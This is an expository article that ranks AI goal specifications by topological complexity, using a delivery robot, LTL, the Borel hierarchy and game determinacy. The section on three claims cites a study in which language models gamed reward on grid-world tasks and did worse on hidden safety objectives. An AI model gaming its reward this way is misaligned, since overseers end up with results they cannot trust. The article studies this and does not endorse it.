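# Classifying specifications of AI goals by their topological complexity

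## Goals as sets of infinite histories

A specification of an agent's goal describes which courses of events count as success. Many agents have no planned end to their work, such as a program that routes phone calls, a controller in a chemical plant, or a robot that serves an office building. For such an agent, a course of events is an infinite sequence, and the goal is a set of infinite sequences. Mathematicians have been able to rank such sets since the early twentieth century, using the Borel hierarchy. The sets at the bottom are those in which membership depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. Sets higher up require more layers of countable unions and intersections to build from these. A goal's place in this ranking is called its level.

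A goal at a higher level takes more layers to define. It might also be harder to learn, harder to supervise and easier to cheat on. Whether it is depends on many separate questions, most of which require some shared vocabulary.

### A delivery robot and five goals

A delivery robot in an office building might have a parcel to deliver, a charger to dock at and a stairwell it could fall down. At each step, the state of the robot and the building includes where the robot is, how full its battery is, who has the parcel and which doors are open. The robot then takes an action, such as moving one metre or putting the parcel down. A history is the infinite sequence of these states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A partial history is a finite beginning of a history. Depending on the field, papers may call a history a run, a trace, a play, a trajectory or an infinite word.

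Goals are easier to write over labels than over raw states. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) uses a labelling function that lists which propositions from a fixed set hold in each state, such as "in the stairwell" or "docked". A history then gives an infinite sequence of lists, and a goal is a set of such sequences. A goal written for one building therefore also makes sense in any other building that has the same labels.

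The usual language for writing goals is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify how programs should behave. It adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Next p" means that p holds one step from now. "Always p" means that p holds from now on, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later step. "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step before then. These operators can be nested. "Always eventually p" means that at every step, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. "Eventually always p" means that from some point on, p always holds.

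Here are five goals for the robot, four of them with LTL formulas:

- Never enter the stairwell: always not *stairwell*.
- Eventually deliver the parcel: eventually *delivered*.
- Recharge infinitely often: always eventually *charging*.
- From some time on, stay docked for good: eventually always *docked*.
- Keep up a long-run average of at least one delivery per hundred steps, on the assumption that new parcels keep arriving.

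No LTL formula describes the last goal, because checking an average requires counting without an upper bound, which LTL can't do. The five goals are meant to be read separately. No history meets both the fourth and the fifth, because a robot that docks for good stops delivering.

These are ordinary examples. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived a catalogue of 22 patterns from them. Their "global avoidance" pattern has the form of the stairwell goal, "visit" that of the delivery goal, and "patrolling" that of the recharging goal. The patterns covered 1,154 of 1,251 formal specifications that the researchers gathered from development tools and research papers. The docking goal has the same form as a classic control exercise in which a motor must swing a pendulum upright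 and hold it there. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write that task as "eventually always up".

A goal is a set of histories, and its specification is the text, formula or automaton that describes that set. A formula can look more complicated than the set it describes. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example "eventually a, or eventually not a", which contains two "eventually"s but is true of every history, so its truth is known before anything has happened. A goal's topological level depends on the set, so rewording a formula without changing its meaning can't change the level.

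A formula can also describe the wrong set. Menghi and colleagues consider a robot that should visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write "eventually (kitchen, and eventually office)". But a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then back to the office satisfies this formula, even though it was supposed to reach the kitchen first. Adding "not office until kitchen" rules this out.

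### Scores instead of sets

A goal defined as a set of histories counts each history as either a success or a failure. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, normally uses numerical scores instead. Yang and colleagues define an objective as a real-valued function on infinite sequences, which gives each history a score. A goal is the special case in which successful histories score 1 and the rest score 0.

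Two scores are very common. The discounted sum adds up the rewards along the history after multiplying the reward at step i by γⁱ, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite but gives the far future very little weight. With γ at 0.99, a delivery a thousand steps from now counts for about 0.00004 of a delivery today. The long-run average treats all times alike, but it may not exist. Suppose the robot works for one day, rests for two, works for four, rests for eight, and continues doubling. The fraction of days worked swings between roughly one third and two thirds forever. The standard fix is to take the lim inf, the lowest value that the running average keeps coming back to, which here is one third. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a finite environment with bounded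 rewards, some optimal strategy has an average that converges, so using the lim inf doesn't affect the best achievable value.

Setting a threshold turns any score into a goal. For example, the fifth goal is the set of histories in which the lim inf of the average delivery rate is at least one delivery per hundred steps.

### Strategies, and two kinds of environment

A strategy is a rule that picks the next action from the partial history so far. In reinforcement learning, a strategy is called a policy and may be randomized. A strategy is positional if its choice of action depends only on the current state.

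What a strategy achieves depends on what the rest of the world does, and there are two standard ways to model that. The pessimistic one is a game. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (2025) describes a version in which two players, Eve and Adam, move a token along the edges of a coloured graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge whenever the token gets there. Play continues forever and produces an infinite sequence of colours. Eve wins if the sequence belongs to the goal, and Adam wins otherwise. Here Eve is the robot, Adam is everything in the building that the robot doesn't control, and the colours are the labels. A strategy for Eve is winning if it succeeds however Adam plays. The textbook *Games on Graphs*, by Fijalkow, Bertrand and colleagues (2023), brings together the results of the field that studies such games.

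The other model is a Markov decision process, where chance replaces the adversary. Each pair of state and action has a fixed probability distribution over the next state. Once the policy is fixed, the probability of any partial history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. These probabilities determine the probability of every goal that can be built from finite tests by countable operations, including all five of the robot's goals. The value of a policy is the probability that the resulting history lies in the goal.

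If the robot knows the transition probabilities, it can compute a good policy. In reinforcement learning it doesn't know them, so Alur and colleagues model the learner's access as a simulator with two commands. One takes an action and returns a randomly drawn next state, and the other resets everything to the start. The simulator can be the real robot, although a real robot can be hard to reset, for example after it falls down a stairwell.

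The same goal can be achievable in one model but not in the other. Suppose a parcel has to go through a swing door that sometimes jams. In the Markov decision process, the door jams with probability 1/2 on each attempt, independently, so the chance of n failures in a row is 1/2ⁿ and a robot that keeps pushing gets through with probability one. In the game, Adam controls the door and can jam it every time, so the robot cannot guarantee that the parcel arrives. Both models include the history in which the door jams forever, but Adam can choose that history in the game, whereas it has probability zero in the Markov decision process.

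Saying that a strategy achieves some goal rules nothing out, because every strategy achieves at least one, the set of histories it can produce. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes the corresponding point about utility functions: any policy maximises the expectation of some utility function. So the interesting question is whether a goal's level of topological complexity is informative when someone has a reason to write that goal down.

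### Why infinite, when every real run ends?

Kazemi and colleagues distinguish episodic tasks, such as a maze or a game of tic-tac-toe, from continuing tasks, such as process control. An episodic task breaks into finite rounds, while a continuing task is one long interaction with no natural last step. Inventing a last step distorts a continuing task. For example, if we tell a delivery robot that the world stops at step 10,000, its best plan is to let its battery run flat at that step, which nobody wants and which is best only because of the invented ending.

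One objection to defining goals as sets of infinite histories is that every real robot eventually stops, so its history is finite. *Time to Reason* (2026) also notes that in planning and process mining (reconstructing business processes from event logs), sequences of unbounded but finite length describe the system more naturally. LTLf, a variant of LTL for finite sequences, exists for this reason.

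Switching to finite sequences loses a distinction between goals, as De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. On a sequence with a last step, "always eventually charging" means only that the robot is charging at the last step. It must be charging then because no later step remains, and if it is, every earlier step has a charge ahead of it. "Eventually always docked" likewise means only that the robot is docked at the last step. If it stays docked from some point to the end, it is docked at the last step, and if it is docked at the last step, that step can serve as the point. Both formulas therefore become conditions on the last step and no longer capture the intended difference between a robot that must keep returning to the charger and one that must eventually stay there.

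Amjad and colleagues offer a better reply for runtime monitoring, the setting where the objection is strongest. They argue that the system's behaviour is infinite and only our observation of it is finite. A partial history then gets one of three verdicts: true if every continuation satisfies the goal, false if none does, and undecided otherwise. One step into the stairwell makes the first goal permanently false, while one delivery makes the second permanently true. The recharging goal stays undecided forever if the robot always remains physically able both to reach the charger and to stay away from it.

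Finite observations can still define such a goal if the definition can refer to infinitely many of them. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) takes a property of finite sequences and quantifies over the finite beginnings, or partial histories, of an infinite sequence. The stairwell goal requires every partial history to avoid the stairwell, while the delivery goal requires some partial history to contain a delivery. Recharging infinitely often means that infinitely many partial histories end at the charger, and docking for good means that all but finitely many end docked. Each of the four goals applies a finite test to partial histories, and the goals differ only in how many must pass.

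The objection still has some force. If a robot is scrapped after ten years, no fact about those ten years settles whether it was on course to recharge infinitely often. Its owner probably cared about something stronger anyway, such as a recharge every eight hours. And if a deployment has a known maximum length, every goal is decided by the end of it, so the upper levels of the ranking are empty. That helps when the maximum is short, but a bound of ten billion steps helps very little with learning or supervision in the meantime. The infinite model idealises a deployment that is long and has no end date anyone can plan around, and results about levels hold for real systems only as far as that description fits.

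### Three claims

"A higher level makes a goal harder" is too vague to test. It splits into three claims, which could easily have different answers.

One prediction is that the higher a goal's level, the more experience an agent needs to find a near-optimal policy, or the weaker the guarantee that any amount of experience can give. A higher-level goal that is provably easier to learn than a lower-level one in the same environments would count against this prediction. So would finding that goals at the bottom are learnable and all goals above them are equally unlearnable, because the level would then mark one important border but would not work as a scale.

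A goal's level might also predict how hard it is to oversee. An overseer sees a partial history and has to say whether the agent has succeeded or failed, or step in before failure becomes certain. If level predicts difficulty, these tasks should get steadily harder as the level rises. One counterexample would be a higher-level goal that an overseer can often settle early, paired with a lower-level goal that no partial history settles. Another would be two goals at the same level, one easy to monitor and the other practically impossible to monitor.

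The claim about gaming is the hardest to make precise. Gaming, or reward hacking, means doing well by the written specification or reward while failing the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports it in current language models on text versions of small grid-world tasks, without any training on those tasks. The models collected high visible reward and did worse on hidden safety objectives. The claim would be that high-level goals are more exposed to gaming, but gaming always involves two goals, the written one and the intended one, and it isn't obvious which one's level should matter. The kitchen and office example already gives some reason to doubt the claim. A finite tour of the building is enough to satisfy either the faulty formula or the repaired one, so both are at the same low level, and the gap between them came from a missing clause.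 Further evidence against the claim would be finding that gaming depends on how far the written goal departs from the intended one, regardless of level.

All three comparisons are fair only if other things stay fixed. A long formula at a low level can easily be harder to handle than a short one at a higher level, and a maze is harder to navigate than a corridor whatever the goal.

The evidence comes from fields that rarely cite one another. Set theorists worked out the levels and asked which infinite games one side can always win. Verification researchers study how to compute strategies and what a monitor can conclude. Reinforcement learning researchers study samples, rewards and gaming. No published work appears to test the three claims together. Many of the individual results are theorems about one class of goals. The general claim that a goal's level predicts its difficulty is mostly an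 inference from them, and a risky one where fields mean different things by "hard".

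## Open, closed, G-delta and higher goals

The ranking of goals starts from a distance between histories, which is smaller the longer they agree before they differ. If two histories agree for exactly j steps, the distance between them is 2⁻ʲ, so histories that differ at the first step are at distance 1 and histories that differ after ten steps are about 0.001 apart. Manna and Pnueli (1990) point out in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* that any function of j that shrinks to zero would work as well as 2⁻ʲ.

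The histories within a given distance of a history are the continuations of one of its partial histories. A goal is therefore open if every successful history has a partial history whose continuations all succeed, which means that every success is certain after finitely many steps. "Eventually deliver" is open because nothing after the delivery can undo it. A goal is closed if its complement is open, so that every failure is certain after finitely many steps, as with "never enter the stairwell".

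We can also use limits to see why the delivery goal isn't closed. A closed set contains the limits of its members. Suppose the robot idles for n steps and then delivers. Each of these histories is a success, but as n grows they converge to the history in which the robot idles forever, which is a failure.

### Goals with a fixed horizon

Some goals, such as "be docked at step 100", are both open and closed, or clopen. Whether a history meets a clopen goal is always settled at some finite step, which may depend on the history. If there are only finitely many labels, one fixed number of steps is enough for all histories.

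To prove this, suppose that no fixed number of steps is enough. Then for every n there is an undecided partial history of length n, meaning that some of its continuations succeed and others fail. Any beginning of an undecided partial history is also undecided, so these partial histories form a tree. The tree is infinite but has only finitely many branches at each point, so we can start at the root and always follow a branch with infinitely many undecided partial histories above it. This gives an infinite history whose finite beginnings are all undecided. But if this history succeeds, one of those beginnings guarantees success because the goal is open, and if it fails, one of them guarantees failure because the goal is closed. Both cases are contradictions, so a fixed horizon must exist.

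The proof depends on the set of labels being finite. Suppose the robot's first reading can be any whole number n, and the goal is to be docked at step n. In every history, whether the robot meets the goal is settled after finitely many steps, but no single horizon is long enough for all histories.

### Counting quantifiers

Recharging infinitely often is neither open nor closed, because no partial history guarantees it or rules it out. It requires that for every n, the robot charges at some step after n. For a fixed n, this is an open goal, so the whole goal is an intersection of countably many open goals, which is called a G-delta set. Docking for good requires that for some n, the robot is docked at every step after n. For a fixed n, this is a closed goal, so the whole goal is a union of countably many closed goals, which is called an F-sigma set. The complement of a G-delta goal is always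 F-sigma, and vice versa.

Set theorists continue this construction and number the classes. Σ⁰₁ is the class of open sets and Π⁰₁ is the class of closed sets. Σ⁰ₙ₊₁ contains the countable unions of Π⁰ₙ sets, Π⁰ₙ₊₁ contains the countable intersections of Σ⁰ₙ sets, and Δ⁰ₙ contains the sets in both Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ. So G-delta is Π⁰₂, F-sigma is Σ⁰₂, and clopen is Δ⁰₁. Each class contains the classes with lower numbers, and a goal's level is the lowest class it belongs to.

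The number is the count of alternating blocks of quantifiers. Two "for every"s in a row count as one block, and quantifiers over a finite range don't count. For example, "charge at least a thousand times" is an open goal, even though it is demanding for a robot.

The delivery-rate goal has three blocks. Let aⱼ be the average number of deliveries per step over the first j steps, and let c be 1/100. The lower long-run average (the lim inf) is at least c if:

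- for every m, there is an i such that for every j ≥ i, aⱼ ≥ c − 1/m.

The first j steps determine whether the innermost condition holds. The quantifiers are for-all, exists, for-all, so the goal is in Π⁰₃, the class of countable intersections of F-sigma sets. *Mean-payoff Games with Partial Observation* (2013) likewise treats a statement about a limit inferior as Π⁰₃.

Now use the upper average instead, which is the highest value that the running average keeps coming back to. It is at least c if:

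- for every m and every i, there is a j ≥ i such that aⱼ ≥ c − 1/m.

The two "for every" quantifiers merge, so this goal is only G-delta. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues (2024) write out this case with c = 0 in *The Power of Counting Steps in Quantitative Games*, and they also write out the lower average with a strict inequality. The lower average is more than c exactly when there are an m and an i such that aⱼ ≥ c + 1/m for every j ≥ i, so this goal is F-sigma. The remaining variant, an upper average of more than c, has the form exists, for-all, exists, which is Σ⁰₃.

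Changing "at least" to "more than" moves the lower-average goal from the third level to the second, and the upper-average goal from the second to the third. A building owner probably wouldn't care whether the contract says "at least" or "more than" one delivery per hundred steps. Even if level measures difficulty, it is sensitive to details that nobody had in mind when choosing the goal.

### Manna and Pnueli's classes

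Verification researchers have their own names for the lower classes. Manna and Pnueli define four basic classes by how many partial histories must pass a finite test, as LTLf+ does. They prove that these classes are exactly the closed, open, G-delta and F-sigma sets. Combining the basic classes with "and", "or" and "not" gives two more.

| Borel class | Manna and Pnueli's name | Partial histories that must pass | Example |
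|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (Π⁰₁) | Safety | All | Never enter the stairwell |
| Open (Σ⁰₁) | Guarantee | At least one | Eventually deliver |
| Finite combinations of open and closed | Obligation | Depends on the combination | Accept no parcel, or eventually deliver one |
| G-delta (Π⁰₂) | Recurrence | Infinitely many | Recharge infinitely often |
| F-sigma (Σ⁰₂) | Persistence | All but finitely many | Dock for good |
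| Finite combinations of G-delta and F-sigma | Reactivity | Depends on the combination | If parcels arrive infinitely often, deliver infinitely often |

Clopen goals, which Yang and colleagues call finitary, are those that are both safety and guarantee goals. The table has no row for the delivery-rate goal because that goal lies above all six classes.

Manna and Pnueli also say that obligation is exactly the overlap of recurrence and persistence. This holds for goals that a finite automaton can recognise, but not for all sets of histories. Suppose the robot waits n steps before its first delivery, and succeeds if the number of further deliveries is odd and no more than n. This goal is both G-delta and F-sigma, but it can't be built from finitely many open and closed goals, because the number needed grows with n.

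The goals that a finite automaton can recognise are called omega-regular, and they include everything that LTL can express. All of them are in Δ⁰₃, meaning both Σ⁰₃ and Π⁰₃. *An Effective Property of ω-Rational Functions* (2018) sketches the reason. Every omega-regular goal is recognised by a deterministic Muller automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the history one label at a time and accepts or rejects it according to which states the machine visits infinitely often. Visiting a given state infinitely often is a G-delta condition, like the recharging goal. Since there are finitely many states, the goal is a finite combination of G-delta sets. Every G-delta set is in Δ⁰₃, and finite combinations of Δ⁰₃ sets are also in Δ⁰₃.

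Determinism matters here because a nondeterministic automaton could have many runs on the same history, and "some run accepts" would add a quantifier over infinite runs.

*Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) describes omega-regular goals as lying in the first two and a half levels of the Borel hierarchy. Goals within that half level vary widely in complexity. In a parity goal, each state has a number, and the highest number that occurs infinitely often must be even. Using more numbers gives more complicated goals, and *Infinite lexicographic products of positional objectives* (2025) notes that parity goals are complete (in a sense defined below) for the finite levels of the difference hierarchy. This hierarchy is a finer ranking with uncountably many levels, all inside Δ⁰₃. A parity goal with four numbers and one with four hundred therefore have the same Borel level, even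 though the second is far more complicated.

Lawrence Landweber showed in 1969 that an algorithm can decide whether an omega-regular goal is open, closed, G-delta or F-sigma.

### Proving that a goal is no simpler than it looks

Writing out a goal's quantifiers gives only an upper bound on its level. For example, "infinitely often, the robot has never yet entered the stairwell" has the form of a G-delta goal, but it is equivalent to "the robot never enters the stairwell", which is closed. To find a goal's exact level, we also have to show that no simpler definition exists.

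The goal of eventually docking for good is not G-delta. Suppose it were, so that it was the intersection of open goals O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on. Let the robot dock and stay docked. If it stayed forever, it would satisfy the docking goal and therefore O₁. Because O₁ is open, it is guaranteed after finitely many steps, whatever the robot does later. The robot then leaves the dock for one step and returns. By the same reasoning, O₂ is guaranteed after finitely many more steps, and the robot leaves again. Repeating this for every Oₙ gives a history that satisfies all of them and should therefore satisfy the docking goal. But the robot leaves the dock infinitely often, so it fails the goal, which is a contradiction. The same argument with charging in place of leaving the dock shows that "eventually never charge again" isn't G-delta, so its complement, recharging infinitely often, isn't F-sigma.

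The general tool for such proofs is Wadge reduction, which William Wadge studied in the 1970s. A goal A reduces to a goal B if there is a continuous translation f such that a history x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. "Continuous" means that any finite beginning of the output depends only on a finite beginning of the input, so a machine could produce the translation while still reading the input. If A reduces to B and B is open, then A is open too, and the same holds for every class in the hierarchy. A goal is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other member reduces to it.

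Recharging infinitely often is complete for G-delta. Take any G-delta goal, written as the intersection of open goals O₁, O₂ and so on. A translator reads a history step by step and tracks the largest k, no greater than the number of steps read, such that the steps so far guarantee O₁ through Oₖ. It writes "charging" whenever k goes up and "not charging" otherwise. If the history is in every Oₙ, then k goes up infinitely often. If the history misses some Oₙ, then k never reaches n, so it goes up only finitely often. The history therefore meets the original goal exactly when its translation recharges infinitely often.

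*An omega-power of a context-free language which is Borel above Delta^0_omega* (2008) gives the same example with sequences of 0s and 1s. Containing a 1 is complete for open sets, and containing infinitely many 1s is complete for G-delta sets. According to the survey *Topological Complexity of Context-Free omega-Languages* (2008), a set is complete for Σ⁰ₙ exactly when it is in Σ⁰ₙ but not in Π⁰ₙ, and the same holds with the two classes swapped. So the short argument about docking is enough to prove that docking for good is complete for F-sigma.

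The delivery-rate goal is complete for Π⁰₃. The proof starts from a standard Π⁰₃-complete set, the infinite sequences of whole numbers in which every number occurs only finitely often. *A positional Π⁰₃-complete objective* (Casares, Ohlmann and Vandenhove, 2024) reduces this set to the goal that a running total tends to infinity. A similar reduction works for delivery rates.

The translator reads whole numbers and writes a delivery log. When it reads n, it adds steps without deliveries until the running average is at most c − c/(n+2), then adds steps with deliveries until the average is at least c again. If some number n occurs infinitely often in the input, the average keeps falling to c − c/(n+2) or below, so the lower average is less than c. If every number occurs only finitely often, the thresholds c − c/(n+2) approach c. The translator may overshoot a threshold by one step, but the effect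 of one step on the average shrinks to zero as the log grows. So the lower average is c, and the goal is met.

The delivery-rate goal therefore isn't omega-regular, since every omega-regular goal is in Δ⁰₃. A goal can be in Δ⁰₃ without being omega-regular, though. The upper-average version is only G-delta, at the same level as recharging, but no finite automaton recognises it, because that would require unbounded counting.

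### Every goal is the intersection of a closed goal and a dense one

Goals can also be classified by whether they are dense, a property that doesn't correspond to any single level. A goal is dense if every partial history has at least one successful continuation, so it's never too late to succeed. Verification researchers call these liveness properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) proposed this definition and proved that every goal is the intersection of a closed goal and a dense one.

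Let G be any goal, and let C be the set of histories whose partial histories can all be continued to a success. C is closed because any history outside C has a partial history with no successful continuation, so every continuation of that partial history is also outside C. Let D be G together with every history outside C. Then G is the intersection of C and D, because both sets contain G and any history in D that isn't in G is outside C.

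It remains to show that D is dense, meaning that every partial history has a continuation in D. If a partial history has a continuation in G, that continuation is also in D. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C, so they are all in D.

Suppose the robot must deliver the parcel and must stay out of the stairwell until then. In LTL this is "not stairwell until delivered". This goal isn't closed, because a robot that idles forever fails without reaching a point where failure is certain. It isn't dense either, because a robot that enters the stairwell before delivering can no longer succeed. C contains the histories in which the robot never enters the stairwell before delivering, including those in which it never delivers. D contains the successful histories plus those in which the robot entered the stairwell before delivering.

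D is a strange goal to give a robot, since the robot can satisfy it by falling down the stairs with the parcel. But the dense part isn't unique. In their treatment of "until", Alpern and Schneider use the simpler dense goal "eventually deliver", and combining it with C also gives exactly the original goal.

The theorem separates the part of a goal whose failure can be observed in finite time from the part whose failure can't, but it doesn't lower the goal's level. Manna and Pnueli show that if a goal belongs to one of their five non-safety classes, so does its dense part D. They describe the two classifications as orthogonal in a sense. "Eventually deliver", "recharge infinitely often", "dock for good" and the delivery-rate goal are all dense, though they are at four different levels.

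Alpern and Schneider also prove that if there are at least two states, every goal G is the intersection of two dense goals. One consists of G plus all histories that eventually stay in state a forever, and the other consists of G plus all histories that eventually stay in a different state b forever. Both are dense, and their intersection is G. So even "never enter the stairwell" is a combination of two goals that no partial history can violate. Even if each of an agent's goals always remains achievable, they may not be achievable together.

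### Scores that effectively settle

Continuous scores in reinforcement learning are the counterpart of clopen goals. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) defines a score as uniformly continuous if for every error ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two histories that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. With finitely many states and actions, every continuous score is uniformly continuous, by a general theorem. The fixed horizon of clopen goals is a special case, because if successes score 1 and failures score 0, then for any ε below 1, histories that agree for H steps must have the same score.

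Discounted sums are continuous. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and two histories agree for the first H steps, numbered 0 to H − 1. Their scores can differ only because of later rewards, so the difference is at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + … = γᴴ / (1 − γ).

This is at most ε once H ≥ ln(ε(1 − γ)) / ln γ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 916.4, so 917 steps are enough. With γ = 0.999 and the same ε, it takes 11,508 steps. Two histories that agree for the required number of steps have nearly the same score, whatever happens afterwards. Yang and colleagues say such objectives "effectively terminate".

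By contrast, a partial history does not narrow the range of possible long-run averages at all. The robot could still deliver at every remaining step, which would make the average 1, or at none, which would make it 0.

Goals that set a threshold on the discounted sum can again differ in level. The goal "have a discounted sum of at least c" is closed, because if the sum falls short of c, at some point the remaining rewards are too small to make up the difference. "More than c" is open for a similar reason. Neither has to be clopen, since the running sum can keep approaching c for as long as the history continues.

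*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extends Manna and Pnueli's classes directly to scores. A score is safe if, whenever a history's score isn't at least v, some partial history already proves it. A real-valued score is safe exactly when every goal of the form "score at least v" is closed. Discounted sums are safe, and so is a server's minimum response time, since one fast response permanently caps the minimum. The average response time, defined with a lim inf, is in the class that generalises persistence. Persistence goals are at the second level, but putting an "at least" threshold on a lim inf can produce a third-level goal, as it does for delivery rates. A score and the goals made from it can therefore rank differently.

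### The level depends on what can happen and what gets recorded

The classification so far assumes that every sequence of labels is a possible history. Real environments rule out many sequences, and this can change a goal's level. That is the main objection to treating level as a property of the goal.

In the simplest case, a deadline makes every goal finite-horizon, even the delivery-rate goal. The environment can also make just one goal finite-horizon. If the sender takes back any parcel that hasn't arrived within 500 steps, "eventually deliver" is finite-horizon in that building, even though the robot runs forever.

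In some environments every episode ends, but not by a known deadline. Alpern and Schneider turn a terminating run into an infinite history by repeating its final state. If the robot's labels show that the episode has ended, the rest of the history is fixed, so every goal is both open and closed among the possible histories. If the environment also has finitely many states and no path through it avoids the end, the earlier tree argument gives a fixed horizon. If instead each step ends the episode with probability 1/100, an endless history is still possible, although its probability is zero, and goals may still differ in level. But only about 0.004% of episodes last beyond 1,000 steps, so the difference will rarely matter.

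Allowing runs to stop at any time without warning has the opposite effect. Amjad and colleagues discuss a setting in which finite sequences count as complete histories alongside infinite ones. An observer then can't assume there will be a next step. Even "be docked at step 100" may never be settled, because the run may stop at step 50. The only goals that finite observation always settles here are the one that every history satisfies and the one that no history satisfies.

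A goal's level also depends on how histories are recorded. Alpern and Schneider count "the variable x changes at every step" as a safety property, but it fails Leslie Lamport's earlier definition, which assumes that repeating a state makes no difference. Extra information in the labels can also lower the level. Suppose the robot's display shows the number of steps until its next charge, goes blank if there will never be another, and is always right. Then "recharge infinitely often" means the same as "the display never goes blank", which is closed. In the extreme case, if the first label correctly indicated whether the history would succeed, any goal would be clopen. No sensor could supply that label, and even the countdown only works if something forces the robot to keep to it.

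Density also depends on the environment. The goal "eventually deliver" is dense among all sequences of labels, but not among those possible in a building where the parcel can fall down the stairwell and break.

The level is still meaningful despite these objections, because most of the changes go in one direction. Ruling out histories can lower a goal's level but can't raise it, since the same formula still defines the goal among the histories that remain. Labelling states one step at a time is a continuous translation, so a goal written over labels can't have a higher level when we view it as a set of raw histories. The level over all sequences of labels is therefore an upper bound in every environment with those labels, as long as runs are infinite. The level may be much lower in a particular building, but finding out requires knowing which histories can occur there, and a robot that is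 still learning about the building doesn't know that.

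## When one side can guarantee the outcome

If Eve, the robot, has no strategy that guarantees her goal, then for each of her strategies Adam, the building, has some sequence of moves that beats it. This doesn't guarantee that Adam has a winning strategy, because different strategies may need different replies, and a winning strategy has to beat all of them without his knowing which one Eve is using. A game is determined if one player has a winning strategy. They can't both have one, because playing the two against each other would produce a history that is both a success and a failure.

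In a game with a fixed number of rounds, determinacy follows from the rule for negating quantifiers. Suppose Eve and Adam each move twice. Eve can guarantee success if there is a move a such that for every reply b there is a move c such that for every reply d, the history is a success. If that is false, then for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d that makes the history a failure, so Adam has a winning strategy. An infinite game would need an infinitely long string of quantifiers, and the rule doesn't automatically extend to those.

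David Gale and F. M. Stewart introduced the standard version of the question in 1953. In a Gale–Stewart game, two players take turns choosing moves from a fixed set, and each sees all earlier moves (perfect information). The first player plays Eve's role and the second plays Adam's. Games on coloured graphs fit this form if an illegal move counts as an immediate loss and a player with nothing to decide makes a dummy move.

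### Counting down to success

Gale and Stewart proved that every game with an open or closed goal is determined. One of the two proofs that Gitman and Hamkins (2015), in *Open determinacy for class games*, sketch works by ranking positions, meaning partial histories. For an open goal such as "eventually deliver", the ranks are as follows:

- A position has rank 0 if success is already certain.
- On Eve's turn, any other position has a rank if she can move to a ranked position. Its rank is one more than the lowest rank she can reach.
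- On Adam's turn, a position has a rank only if all his moves lead to ranked positions. Its rank is then the smallest number that is at least as large as all of theirs.

From a position of rank 7, the robot can deliver within seven of its own moves, whatever the building does. But whole numbers may not be enough. Suppose a clerk can name any whole number n, and the robot must then collect n signatures, one per move, before it delivers. The rank is n + 1 once the clerk has spoken, but before that, no whole number is sure to cover the moves the robot will need. Ranks therefore have to be ordinals, which continue past the whole numbers with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The position before the clerk speaks has rank ω. The proof needs only the fact that ordinals can't keep decreasing forever. Any step down from ω, for example, lands on a whole number, and only finitely many steps remain from there.

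If the starting position has a rank, Eve wins. On each of her turns she moves to a lower rank, and Adam can neither raise the rank nor leave the ranked positions. Since the rank can't fall forever, play reaches rank 0.

If the starting position has no rank, Adam wins. When it is Eve's turn in an unranked position, all her moves lead to unranked positions, since otherwise the position would have a rank. When it is Adam's turn, at least one move leads to an unranked position, and he takes it. Play therefore never reaches a position where success is certain, and because the goal is open, the resulting history is a failure.

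For a closed goal such as "never enter the stairwell", we swap the players. Getting the robot into the stairwell is an open goal for Adam, so we rank positions by how soon he can force it. If the starting position has no rank, the robot wins by always moving to positions without one. For the delivery goal, by contrast, the robot wins by counting down through the ranks. If Adam always has finitely many moves to choose from, those ranks are all whole numbers, so a robot that can guarantee delivery can guarantee it by a deadline known at the start.

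### Martin's theorem

These ranks don't work for recharging infinitely often, because no position makes success or failure certain. Philip Wolfe proved determinacy for second-level goals in 1955, and Morton Davis extended it to the third level in 1964. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that every game with a Borel goal is determined. Either Eve can guarantee the goal or Adam can prevent it, however many layers of countable unions and intersections the goal takes. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2025) gives a proof in about 5,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

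Building complicated determined goals from simple ones by induction fails, because the union of two determined goals may not be determined. Martin's later proof, which Manthe follows, instead replaces each game with an easier one that has bigger moves. For the stairwell goal, Eve's first move in the new game includes a set of rules that she commits to, though they may leave her some choices. Adam then either names a finite course of events that obeys Eve's rules and ends in the stairwell, or concedes and commits himself to rules under which she stays out of it. Both players must then keep to what they announced. The winner is known after two moves, which makes the goal clopen.

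The most involved part of the proof is converting strategies for this new game into strategies for the original, which has no announcements. For a countable union of goals, the proof simplifies one goal at a time. Each step leaves more of the early moves unchanged, so the sequence of games has a limit. In the limit game every goal in the union is clopen, so the union is open, and one more simplification makes it clopen.

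Martin's theorem establishes that a winning strategy exists, but it gives no method for finding one and no limit on how much of the history a player must remember to follow it. Finkel's *Infinite Games Specified by 2-Tape Automata* (2013) studies goals defined by nondeterministic one-counter automata, which are finite automata with a counter they can raise, lower and test for zero. One such goal is one that the second player can prevent, but only with a strategy that no program can compute. This remains true even if the program has an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), or any of the stronger oracles obtained by repeating this step through the computable ordinals. Finkel also gives a list of automata for which one player always has a winning strategy, although no algorithm can determine from the automaton which player has it.

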